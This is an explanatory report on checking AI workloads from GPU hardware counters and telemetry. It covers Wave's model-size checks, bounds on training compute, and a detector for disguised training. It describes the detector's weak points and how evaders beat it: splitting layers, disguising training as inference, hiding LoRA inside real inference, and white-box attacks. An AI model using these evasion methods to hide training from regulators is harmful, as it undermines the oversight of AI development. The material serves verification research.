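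The same reply recommends Nsight Systems, a less intrusive NVIDIA tool, to anyone studying a whole application. Nsight Systems records a timeline of kernels and data transfers while the program runs once at nearly normal speed. It can also sample the chip's counters at fixed intervals, by default 10,000 times a second, and it reports device-memory reads and writes as separate rates. Each sample covers 100 microseconds, long enough to blur several short decode kernels together, but an optimizer update on a large model lasts tens of milliseconds and would span hundreds of samples. Nsight Systems may therefore be good enough to show when a chip writes heavily to memory, without any replay.

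### From bytes loaded to the size of a matrix

A kernel that multiplies its input by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights has to load every weight at least once. At 2 bytes per weight, it must load at least 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 33.6 MB. A kernel that loaded only 33.6 MB therefore cannot have used a larger matrix at that precision. If an operator says that a kernel used an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which would take up 134 MB, the claim is false if the kernel loaded only 33.6 MB.

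Matrices of this size are ordinary. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, used Nsight Compute to profile four models on an H100, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model dimensions they list give these weight sizes for each of its 32 layers:

| Multiplication | Weight matrix | Size at 2 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
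| Queries, keys and values for attention | 4,096 × 6,144 | 50.3 MB |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 MB |
| Feed-forward, first stage | 4,096 × 28,672 | 234.9 MB |
| Feed-forward, second stage | 14,336 × 4,096 | 117.4 MB |

The whole layer comes to 436 MB, and the 32 layers to about 14 GB. Four kernels with loads in these proportions, repeating 32 times for each token of the answer, would be good evidence of a model with this architecture.

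Read traffic gives only an upper bound on a matrix's size. A kernel can load the same weights several times, for example when many SMs each need a copy, so a reading of 100 MB could come from a 100 MB matrix or from a 33.6 MB matrix loaded three times. The input also adds to the total, which makes decode a better phase than prefill for measuring a matrix. In decode, each request adds one row of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB. In prefill, a prompt of 8,000 tokens adds about 66 MB, which is more than the 33.6 MB of weights.

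The counters record bytes, so the verifier has to establish the number format before working out how many weights there are. At 8 bits per weight, 33.6 MB would hold twice as many weights as at 16 bits.

A verifier could count arithmetic instead of bytes, but the count can mislead during decode. On the H100, the instruction for multiplying 16-bit matrices always handles 64 rows at once, so with one request in the batch, 63 of the rows are padding. Siavashi and colleagues conclude that a kernel's reported computing rate overstates the useful matrix work by a factor of 64 for a batch of one request, falling to 8 for a batch of eight. A verifier who took that rate at face value would infer too large a matrix or too many users, but the padding does not change the number of weights loaded.

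Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. Siavashi and colleagues also profiled one of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layers each contain 128 alternative blocks, or experts, and use eight of them per token. With a single request in the batch, one decode step loads about a sixteenth of the expert weights, so the loads from that step understate the size of the whole model. The verifier would have to watch many steps to estimate the full size, and even then could not tell directly whether two kernels had loaded the same experts or different ones.

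### Wave

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship between counters and matrix sizes, and aims to check an operator's claims about the size of its model without seeing the weights. It reads the counters through Nsight Compute. Xu, Gong and colleagues presented the work at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems, and published the code and data in sept-usc's *Wave* repository on GitHub.

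According to the repository's README, a preliminary experiment on an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, measures how the arithmetic in matrix-multiplication kernels varies with a Llama model's width and number of layers. Another compares the bytes loaded by the kernel that computes queries, keys and values with the theoretical number. To check a model, Wave profiles it for two tokens, the first from prefill and the second from decode, and uses the decode readings. A script extracts the counters for each kernel, and a solver then searches for a model that violates the declared size limit but still fits those counters. The counters are consistent with cheating if the solver finds such a model, and support the declaration if none exists.

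The limit can be a minimum or a maximum. A customer who pays for a large model wants a minimum, since the provider could save money by serving a smaller one, while a regulator that restricts large models wants a maximum. For each kind, the tests set the declared figure at 0.75 times and 1.25 times the model's true size.

| Declared limit | Is the declaration true? | Correct result | Error if the solver gets it wrong |
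|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 0.75 × true size | Yes | No solution | False positive |
| Minimum of 1.25 × true size | No | Solution | False negative |
| Maximum of 0.75 × true size | No | Solution | False negative |
| Maximum of 1.25 × true size | Yes | No solution | False positive |

These tests check whether Wave can detect a discrepancy of about 25%. That sensitivity is enough to catch a provider who promises a 70-billion-parameter model and serves an 8-billion-parameter one. The tests give little evidence of whether Wave could catch an operator whose model is 5% over a legal limit, though a regulator could allow for this by setting the limit below the size it cares about. The minimum-size tests cover several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100.

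The README describes an attack on the maximum-size check in which the operator splits a layer's matrix multiplication into several smaller ones, so that each kernel loads less and the model looks smaller. For example, a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 is 8.4 MB at 16 bits, and splitting it gives two kernels that load 4.2 MB each. The data cover a small model of that width with four requests in the batch. There are fourteen cases: one with no splitting, three with every layer split, and ten in which the attack splits between one and five layers at random. With only fourteen cases, even if Wave got every one right and they were a fair sample of what an attacker might do, the error rate could still be as high as about 19% at the usual 95% confidence level.

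Splitting hides the size of each matrix but leaves the total unchanged, since every weight still has to be loaded. A verifier could add up the loads over a whole decode step if it can tell where each step begins and ends. An honest operator has little reason to split layers so finely, because each launch takes time. Siavashi and colleagues allow 5 microseconds per launch, which is longer than an H100 needs to read 8.4 MB. But reading the 235 MB matrix in Llama 3 takes almost 80 microseconds, so an extra launch would add about 6% to the attacker's time for that matrix.

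Wave's README gives no error rates or overheads. Rahman and Tajdari say Wave identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, but the README describes no test that sorts workloads into types. It scores the size checks by false positives and false negatives. The accuracy figure is therefore a poor basis for judging how often Wave would wrongly flag an operator or miss an oversized model.

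Rahman and Tajdari also report that Wave's overhead is 1,200% to 5,300%, which means a program takes 13 to 54 times as long. The range is plausible given how Nsight Compute works. Wave's own overhead scripts run inference on all three GPUs, once collecting a single timing metric and once collecting Wave's full set, so they can separate the profiler's basic overhead from that of the additional counters. With this much overhead, Wave could be used for inspections in which the operator runs its declared model for a few tokens under supervision. The inspector would then need some other way to confirm that the chips run the same model at other times.

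Collecting this kind of data faster would probably require different chips. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding a monitoring unit to each SM and a checker elsewhere on the GPU that compares each kernel's readings with reference readings for that kernel. Both run alongside the kernel without stalling it, and the estimated slowdown is minimal, mainly from moving samples and reference data over connections the kernel also uses. The design checks that a known kernel behaved as expected, so a verifier would still need reference readings for every kernel the operator was allowed to run.

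### What write counts could add for training

Wave tested inference, and the README describes no experiment on a training step. The counters it uses should still be informative about training, mainly because of the optimizer.

In decode with 32 requests, the kernel for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix reads about 33.8 MB of weights and input and writes 0.26 MB of output, so reads exceed writes by more than a hundred to one. If the chip is instead training the same matrix with Adam, a widely used optimizer, it reads each weight, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back the new weight and both averages. With these values stored at 32 bits, this comes to 268 MB read and 201 MB written, a ratio of four to three.

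The backward pass is harder to distinguish from inference. The gradient for the weights is the same size as the weight matrix regardless of how many tokens are in the batch, while the output of a forward multiplication grows with the number of tokens. With exactly 4,096 tokens, the two kernels in this example read and write the same amounts. A single prefill kernel could therefore resemble one from the backward pass, but the resemblance would be hard to maintain across batches of different sizes.

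The optimizer's writes are large and regular. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each Adam update of the kind described above writes 96 GB across the GPUs that share the model. An inference server also writes its KV cache to device memory, but the amount depends on how many tokens it processes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 writes about 0.13 MB of cache per token, so a server would have to process roughly 730,000 tokens to write as much as one update does.

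These counts record how many bytes a kernel wrote but not where, so the verifier has to infer from the volume that the weights changed. Loading a new model onto a GPU also writes every weight, but matching traffic then arrives over PCIe or another link. Some ordinary training methods weaken the signal. Many developers add up the gradients from several batches before each update, which makes the writes less frequent. Others use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. With LoRA, the backward pass still runs through the full model, but the optimizer may write less than a hundredth as much, so a verifier who looked only for large, regular writes would miss the training.

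## Turning counter readings into an estimate of training compute

Laws and draft treaties set thresholds based on the total number of operations in a training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025. A run may last months on thousands of chips, and nobody can profile every kernel for that long, so a verifier would have to estimate the total from the always-on counters.

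Outsiders already estimate training compute without counters. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a database of AI models, explains in *Estimation* that it prefers to count operations from a model's design and training data. When those are secret, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, but it has to assume how fully the developer used the chips, which makes the estimate less accurate. A counter reading can replace that assumption with a measurement.

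### An upper bound on operations

Tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in AI, so the basic calculation uses DCGM's tensor active field:

operations ≤ sum over all chips of (tensor active × peak rate × time)

Multiplying busy time by the peak rate gives an upper bound on the arithmetic done, since the peak rate assumes that every busy cycle does as much arithmetic as the hardware allows. The true figure is usually lower, because a cycle counts as busy even if much of its work is padding, as in decode with few users.

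NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 16-bit precision. This figure is for sparse matrices, where zeros follow a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. The datasheet notes that the rate without sparsity is half as high, or about 989 trillion.

Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for a day with an average tensor active reading of 50%. They can perform at most 10,000 × 0.5 × 989 trillion × 86,400 seconds, or about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, at 16 bits. At that rate they would need at least 234 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the operator has had the chips for only six months and the reading has averaged 50% throughout, it cannot have completed a 16-bit run of that size on them, whatever software it used.

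The bound would be about 15% too high for NVIDIA's A100 test program, which reached 81% of the chip's peak speed with tensor active at 93%. That program only multiplies matrices, and the overestimate should be larger for real programs with small or awkwardly shaped matrices.

The formula can also underestimate compute in two ways. First, the datasheet's 989 trillion operations per second corresponds to a clock of about 1.83 GHz, but an H100 can run at up to 1.98 GHz, so a chip at its top clock could exceed the bound by about 8%. Using the running total of busy cycles avoids this, since the arithmetic in a busy cycle doesn't depend on the clock. Second, the formula leaves out the general-purpose cores. They add at most about an eighth of the tensor cores' peak, so the omission matters mainly when the operator has kept the tensor cores idle. A verifier can add the general-purpose cores' contribution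 in the same way, using DCGM's separate activity fields for them.

The bound is less useful when the limit is low. The same 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in 2.3 days, so any large inference service would pass it every few days without training anything. A low total could rule out a violation only for a small cluster, such as one near the draft's 16-chip limit.

### Number formats

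Tensor active does not record the number format, and the peak rate depends on it. The table applies the example above to the formats in NVIDIA's specifications, without sparsity.

| Format | Peak per H100, trillion operations a second | Shortest time to 10²⁶ for 10,000 H100s at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 117 days |
| 16-bit | 989 | 234 days |
| 32-bit (TF32) | 495 | 468 days |
| 64-bit | 67 | 9.5 years |

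A verifier who doesn't know the number format has to assume the fastest, 8-bit, which doubles the bound. Developers have reason to train at 8 bits, and NVIDIA designed the H100's 8-bit floating-point format for training as well as inference. NVIDIA's software can also switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer to the next, so the true peak for a training run may lie anywhere between the first two rows. DCGM's separate fields for integer and half-precision work narrow the range, but none is labelled for 8-bit floating point.

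The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models call for counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Commission lets developers estimate their training compute by tracking GPU use, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Not knowing the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit operations can by itself cause a larger error than that.

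The verifier and the developer also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Tensor cores multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chip specifications usually count this step as two operations, while some profilers count it as one. If the developer reports a total from one of those profilers and the verifier calculates a total from the datasheet, the totals will differ by a factor of two even though both parties are honest.

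### Estimating from power

The bound gives a maximum, but a verifier may also want a best guess. *FLOP Around and Find Out* (2026) describes an attempt to make one from power, DRAM active and NVLink traffic, using two V100s, a GPU from 2017. The method measures the energy the chips use above their idle level, subtracts the energy used for moving data and for fixed overhead, and divides the remainder by the energy needed for one trillion operations. The experimenter set these energy values by running training jobs whose operation counts were known from the sizes of their matrices.

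The tests covered 88 small training configurations that used random tokens and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. The experimenter repeatedly calibrated the method on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. With all three signals, the median error was 15.1%. Power alone did better, at 12.9%, and a small neural network trained on the three signals reached 10.4%. Data movement probably added little because the jobs were all 16-bit training, for which energy and arithmetic rise together.

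The experimenter then wrote training jobs designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of 10²⁶ operations would appear to be 5.9 × 10²⁵, so a verifier relying on the method would have to set its threshold well below the legal limit. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, on hardware several generations old, so a determined operator might mislead the estimator more. The test also included only training jobs. The method would produce an estimate for an inference service that used the same energy, and that estimate would not show that no training had taken place.

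### Arithmetic intensity

If totals cannot separate training from inference, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic might. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from device memory. Cankur, Austin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2026), calculate it from DCGM readings. For the tensor cores, the formula is:

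arithmetic intensity = (tensor active × peak rate) / (DRAM active × peak memory bandwidth)

An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. If tensor active is 50% and DRAM active is 25%, the chip is doing 495 trillion operations and moving 0.84 TB each second, or about 590 operations per byte.

The roofline model, a standard tool in performance engineering, uses arithmetic intensity to predict how fast a program can run. A program cannot exceed the chip's peak rate or its own arithmetic intensity multiplied by the memory bandwidth. On a graph of speed against intensity, these limits form a sloping line that meets a flat one, like the outline of a roof. On an H100, the lines meet at about 295 operations per byte, which is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A program below that intensity is memory-bound,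 meaning its tensor cores wait for data, and a program above it is compute-bound.

A single matrix multiplication shows where training and inference fall. A kernel that multiplies T tokens by an n × n weight matrix performs 2Tn² operations. At 16 bits it moves 2n² bytes of weights, 2Tn bytes of input and 2Tn bytes of output, if each number crosses the memory interface once. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives Tn / (n + 2T). For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama 3, the results are:

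| Tokens in the kernel | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 |
| 345 | 295 (the H100's meeting point) |
| 4,096 | 1,365 |

Decode processes one token per user at a time, so it is memory-bound unless it serves several hundred users at once. Training and prefill are both compute-bound because they process thousands of tokens together. In the backward pass, the kernel that computes the weight gradient reads two T × n matrices and writes one n × n matrix, so it does the same arithmetic and moves the same number of bytes as the forward kernel. Arithmetic intensity therefore depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once, and very little on whether it is training.

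The readings also make decode harder to distinguish from training. The H100 pads small batches to 64 rows, so the formula would give an intensity of around 64 for a single user, when the useful figure is 1. In NVIDIA's A100 test, DRAM active read 0.000 throughout, presumably because the matrices fitted in the chip's cache. The formula then divides by zero, and we can conclude only that the program hardly used device memory.

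### Inference in the training range

Rahman and Tajdari tested how often inference looks like training by this measure. They ran 286 configurations that involved no training on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 94 GB of memory, and compared them with the range of intensities they had found for training at 32-bit precision. Of the 286, 101 (35%) fell inside the training range. The configurations belonged to six families:

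| Family | Configurations | Relation to the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill (three sizes of GPT-2) | 115 | Almost exactly matches training at 32 bits |
| Image recognition with ResNet | 95 | Enters the range as batches grow |
| Language-model decode (two sizes of GPT-2) | 30 | Stays memory-bound |
| Image recognition with vision transformers | 19 | Enters the range with one image at a time |
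| Models converted to other number formats | 18 | Format shifts the intensity |
| Forward pass of ResNet-50 without the backward pass | 9 | Closest to training in what it computes |

Most of the overlap follows from the arithmetic above. ResNet, an older type of image-recognition network, uses the same weights for each image, so larger batches do more operations each time the weights are loaded. A vision transformer cuts each image into patches, often about 200, and processes them together much as a language model processes the tokens of a prompt, so it reuses the weights many times even for a single image. Converting a model to a smaller number format reduces the bytes moved but not the number of operations, so the intensity rises even though the task hasn't changed.

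Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult configurations, and the 35% depends on how many of each kind they included, so it is not a false-alarm rate for a data centre. The language models were also small and ran on a single chip, but the overlap would probably persist with larger models, since prefill for a large model handles thousands of tokens at once. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform, which gives prefill its own GPUs. In a service set up this way, those chips could stay in the training range all day. Because of this overlap, Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier mainly on how readings change over time.

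### Ordinary work on a supercomputer

Data centres also run work that is neither training nor inference. Cankur and colleagues studied such work on Perlmutter, a supercomputer for scientific research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with 7,168 A100s. They took DCGM readings every ten seconds throughout March 2025 and matched them to the scheduler's records. They dropped staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPU, which left 75,703.

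About 28% of the jobs, or 21,165, registered tensor core activity. Of these, 13,721 combined it with 64-bit arithmetic and nothing else. Scientific simulation commonly needs 64-bit precision and language models do not, so many of these 13,721 jobs were probably not AI despite their tensor activity. The threshold for counting a unit as used was low, at around 0.5% average activity, and a verifier could set it higher.

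Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of the jobs as memory-bound. That figure is probably too high for the whole machine, because they compared only 64-bit arithmetic with memory traffic. A job that used the tensor cores and no 64-bit arithmetic would have an intensity of zero and count as memory-bound, however busy the tensor cores were. The researchers report similar proportions for the other units, but measuring each unit alone has the same problem. A verifier should add up the operations of all the units before dividing by the bytes of memory traffic.

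GPU utilization also varied a great deal during many of the jobs. Cankur and colleagues measured this variation as one minus the ratio of a GPU's average utilization to its peak. Among jobs averaging below 30% utilization, two thirds scored above 0.7, meaning the average was less than a third of the peak. Among jobs averaging above 70%, nine in ten scored below 0.3. Large swings in activity are common in ordinary scientific work, so a verifier would need to look for a more specific sign of training, such as swings at regular intervals. In 12% of the four-GPU jobs, three of the GPUs did nothing, because the scheduler assigns whole servers even to users who need one chip.

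The study did not label jobs as training, inference or simulation, so it gives no error rate for any method of telling them apart. Its mix of work is also typical of a research laboratory. A verifier at a commercial AI data centre would see fewer simulations and much more inference.

### Which operations count

Counter readings can put a limit on estimates of how much a set of chips computed, but they do not show the computation's purpose, which legal definitions of training compute depend on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates private synthetic data to train a large model must count the operations used to generate it. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. On the chip, this is ordinary inference, but the same inference for paying customers does not count, and neither does generating synthetic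 data that the developer makes public.

The developer also need not count some work that resembles training, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data, exploratory research that only teaches its staff better methods, and the training of a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Some of the arithmetic in a training run may not count toward its training compute. To save memory, developers often discard the activations from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so recomputing everything raises the work for each token from the equivalent of about three forward passes to about four. The guidelines exempt the recomputation, but a verifier working from tensor active would include it and arrive at a total about a third above the developer's figure.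 The verifier could not tell from the counters whether the difference was recomputation or training that the developer had left out.

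## Detecting disguised training from one-second telemetry

A verifier who cannot separate training from inference by totals or arithmetic intensity can look at how the readings change from second to second. Researchers first did this to help data centres run more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 training jobs from an MIT computing cluster and tried to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job used from one minute of seven GPU readings. Their best method was right 93% of the time. However, every job was training, and nobody was trying to disguise the jobs.

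In a June 2026 paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Rahman and Tajdari studied how to detect training that someone is trying to disguise. They built a detector that uses basic GPU telemetry, wrote programs that disguised training to get past it, improved the detector, and went through this cycle five times. They assume that the telemetry readings are genuine.

### The readings and the runs

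The detector uses nine NVML readings, taken once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, the SM clock, the memory clock, and PCIe traffic sent and received. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. They are among the crudest readings available, and none measures tensor-core activity. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a monitor with more information would do at least as well, so their results set a lower bound on what telemetry can achieve. That seems right if the detector has enough examples to learn from.

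The dataset covers 1,404 recorded runs on nine GPU models: three consumer products (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090) and six data-centre chips, from the A100 to the B200.

| Type of work | Runs | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Small image and language models, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs, LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
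| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, the rest image recognition, speech and image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video, idle chips |

The runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging under three minutes each, whereas the runs that a treaty would restrict last weeks or months. Loading the model and reserving memory take up a much larger share of a three-minute recording, and some of the detector's inputs, such as the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds, describe this start-up period. A verifier who began watching in the middle of a long run would not have that information.

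### From readings to a verdict

Software cuts the telemetry into overlapping 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds, and calculates 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Most (117) are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each of the nine readings. Others describe patterns in time. Autocorrelation measures how closely a reading resembles the same reading 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, so a pattern that repeats every ten seconds gives a high value at ten. A Fourier transform of the power readings detects cycles of other lengths. The rest include how fast memory use grows, how much of the time the chip is idle, and how much power it draws for a given utilization.

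A random forest uses these features to estimate the probability that the window contains training. The forest here averages the outputs of 400 decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. An algorithm chooses the tests from labelled examples, and each tree gets a random part of the data and features so that the trees make different mistakes. The verifier decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might choose a lower threshold than a cloud company would and accept more false alarms.

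Rahman and Tajdari also tried XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, and it did almost exactly as well. Their logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, was about eight percentage points worse, so a good deal of the information is in how the features combine.

The paper recommends a version with two stages. The first forest uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI at all. If it is, a second forest decides between training and inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Those levels differ between chips, and an evader can set them deliberately, for example by holding power down to a level typical of inference. The second forest has to rely on how the readings vary and repeat. The paper gives scores only for the task as a whole, so it is hard to know how much of the accuracy comes from telling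 AI from cryptocurrency mining and how much from the harder task of telling training from inference.

With one reading a second, the detector can follow only cycles longer than two seconds, and small models complete many training steps in that time. The detector therefore probably depends less on the rhythm of training steps than on coarser properties, such as how much the readings vary. Its 98.15% accuracy with five-second windows supports this, because about five readings can hardly show a rhythm.

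### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar work

Over the whole collection, the detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the detector flagged |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of flagged windows that really were training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that the detector flagged |

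The researchers got these figures by dividing the runs into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group. But each program had eight or nine runs on average, so the detector had usually trained on other runs of the program it was being tested on. Leaving out one whole program at a time is a better test. Under that test, accuracy on undisguised work was 97.6%, so familiarity with the program made little difference there.

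The precision figure would not apply in a real data centre, because precision depends on how common training is, and training made up about 62% of the runs. If a verifier checked 10,000 windows from an inference service and 100 of them were secretly training, the detector would flag about 99 of those 100, but also about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in four would be real. The verifier could investigate only chips that the detector flags for most of an hour, which works well if false alarms occur at random. If they come mainly from particular programs, the detector would keep flagging a chip for as long as it ran one of those programs.

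Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work. A classifier with that accuracy would have no false positives, since innocent work is undisguised, so the 3.06% false-positive rate must belong to a different classifier. The 100% probably comes from a classifier trained only on undisguised runs, and adding examples of disguised training probably made later versions flag more innocent work. After the last round, the researchers collected more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre chips, which suggests that they had met this problem. They do not give a false-positive rate for each round, so it is unclear how much each improvement in detection increased false positives.

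When the detector trained on eight GPU models and was tested on the ninth, its accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and at least 99.4% for the B200. These scores probably cover only undisguised runs, because they are higher than the 98.2% for the whole collection even though testing on an unseen model should be harder. A detector trained on one data-centre model was over 90% accurate on the others, but one trained on a single consumer model was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

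A regulator with recordings from a range of data-centre chips could therefore expect the detector to work on a similar new chip. The test is weaker evidence that it would work on a new generation. When the researchers held back the B200, the training data still included two consumer chips from the same Blackwell generation, and it also included close relatives of each A100 and H100 model. The only generation they left out completely was Ada Lovelace, and they had tested only one chip from it, a laptop model.

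*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another workshop study from 2026, tested a detector trained only on recordings of Llama training runs. The detector measured how far other workloads were from those recordings. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to them, while inference and the training of an image-recognition network were further away. Training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The tests used one GPU. This design avoids having to collect examples of every kind of legitimate work, but it would make evasion easier, since disguised training would only have to look unlike ordinary training, whereas it has to resemble a particular other kind of work to evade Rahman and Tajdari's detector.

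### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, the researchers wrote new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, measured how many it detected, and then "hardened" the detector by adding the disguised runs to its training data. Each range below runs from the worst-detected strategy in that round to the best-detected.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected before hardening | Detected after hardening, with the tested strategy left out |
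|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating work other than AI | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training over a server's GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Using knowledge of the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

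Once the detector had trained on examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy 100% of the time in every round. This result is the least useful to a verifier, who will not have examples of a real cheater's strategy. The last column is more realistic because the detector trained on the other disguises but not on the one being tested.

Even the last column may overstate how well the detectors would handle truly new disguises. Some of the strategies are similar, including the four for several GPUs, so leaving one out still leaves others like it in the training data. The column before it shows how each detector performed against a kind of disguise that nobody had yet considered. By round 3, the detector had trained on nine families of disguise, but it identified only about half of the training disguised as inference. It did much better in round 4, where several of the disguises recombined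 earlier ones, and then worse again in round 5.

Detection of left-out strategies averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that did not use inside knowledge, and 92.2% over all 20. (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives 98.2% as the average for left-out strategies, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection.) The minimum matters more than the average, because a cheater who can try several disguises will use the one that works best. The lowest rate without inside knowledge was 59%, for a strategy from the first round.

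Disguises also make training less efficient, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude from this that hiding a frontier-scale run would be uneconomic. They did not measure the loss of efficiency, which they leave for future work. *Workload Identification* measured it for four disguises on an H200. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the disguises reduced the number of tokens trained on per second by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, the cheater would need more than three times as many chips or as much time. That would be a heavy burden for a company with competitors, but a government with spare chips might accept it.

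### Evaders who know the detector

A white-box evader knows exactly how the detector works and can design the disguise around it. Rahman and Tajdari present this as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the classifier from the regulator. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that verifiers should assume evaders have this knowledge, because states would insist on inspecting any detector used on them.

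The round 4 detector missed white-box disguises up to 94% of the time. After it was hardened against other disguises, the detector identified 87% of white-box fine-tuning that changed all of the model's weights, but 43% when the evader used LoRA and mixed it with real inference. LoRA is hard to detect because the optimizer updates so few parameters that each update leaves only a faint trace. *Workload Identification* used a different instrument and also found LoRA mixed with inference the hardest of its cases.

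Whether a 43% detection rate is good enough for a verifier depends on how the misses are distributed. If every 30-second window had an independent 43% chance of raising an alarm, the 120 windows in an hour would produce about 51 alarms, compared with about four from a chip that was not training, and a verifier would easily notice the difference. But the 43% is an average over three versions of the disguise, and detection may have varied widely among them, as it did before hardening, when detection rates for the white-box disguises ranged from 6% to 100%. If the detector misses one version in nearly every window, watching for longer will not reveal that version.

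How much this gap matters also depends on the rule being enforced. LoRA adjusts an existing model, so an evader could not use it in place of the long initial training run that creates a large new one. The gap would matter much more for a rule against improving existing models.

### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari's main theoretical argument, titled "An Involuntary Witness", rests on the backward pass, which makes training use about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An evader can shift the energy use in time or train less, but cannot make training use the same energy as inference and still update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy-based features may become more important as evaders defeat other features.

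The argument holds only for a fixed number of tokens, and none of the nine readings counts tokens. The monitor has only the chip's power and the time, and the chip's power limit is the same for training and inference. When an H100 limited to 700 watts switches from inference to training, it takes longer to process each token rather than drawing 2,100 watts.

Power alone cannot distinguish training from inference, because busy inference servers can also draw close to a chip's power limit. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on several NVIDIA GPUs. In both kinds of work, power rose with the load until it neared the chip's limit, after which more work made the job take longer without raising power. The fitted inference curve levels off at about 660 watts on an H100, which has a 700-watt limit. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension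 in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) reports that prefill on an A100 reached the chip's rated 400 watts, and that decode with many simultaneous users reached about 95% of that.

Inference can draw more power than training. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tested servers that each had four H100s and a rated power of 3.5 kilowatts, including the host processors. Inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts under heavy demand, while none of their training and fine-tuning jobs stayed close to rated power. In whole data centres simulated from these recordings, the inference centre peaked at 80% of its rated power and the training and fine-tuning centre at about 73%. The language-model job among the training and fine-tuning jobs used very small batches and kept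 part of its data in the host's memory, so its GPUs spent time waiting. Better tuning would raise the power draw of training, but it can also raise that of inference.

Lightly loaded inference draws much less power. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed for inference, reports that H100s serving a 70-billion-parameter model to 32 users drew 90% of their rated power in prefill but only 34% in decode. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, reports that the A100 and H100 drew 50% to 60% of rated power in decode with an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures are compatible with those of Topcu and colleagues because power in decode depends heavily on how many users the chip is serving. Low power over a long period is therefore some evidence against intensive training, but high power does little to distinguish training from inference.

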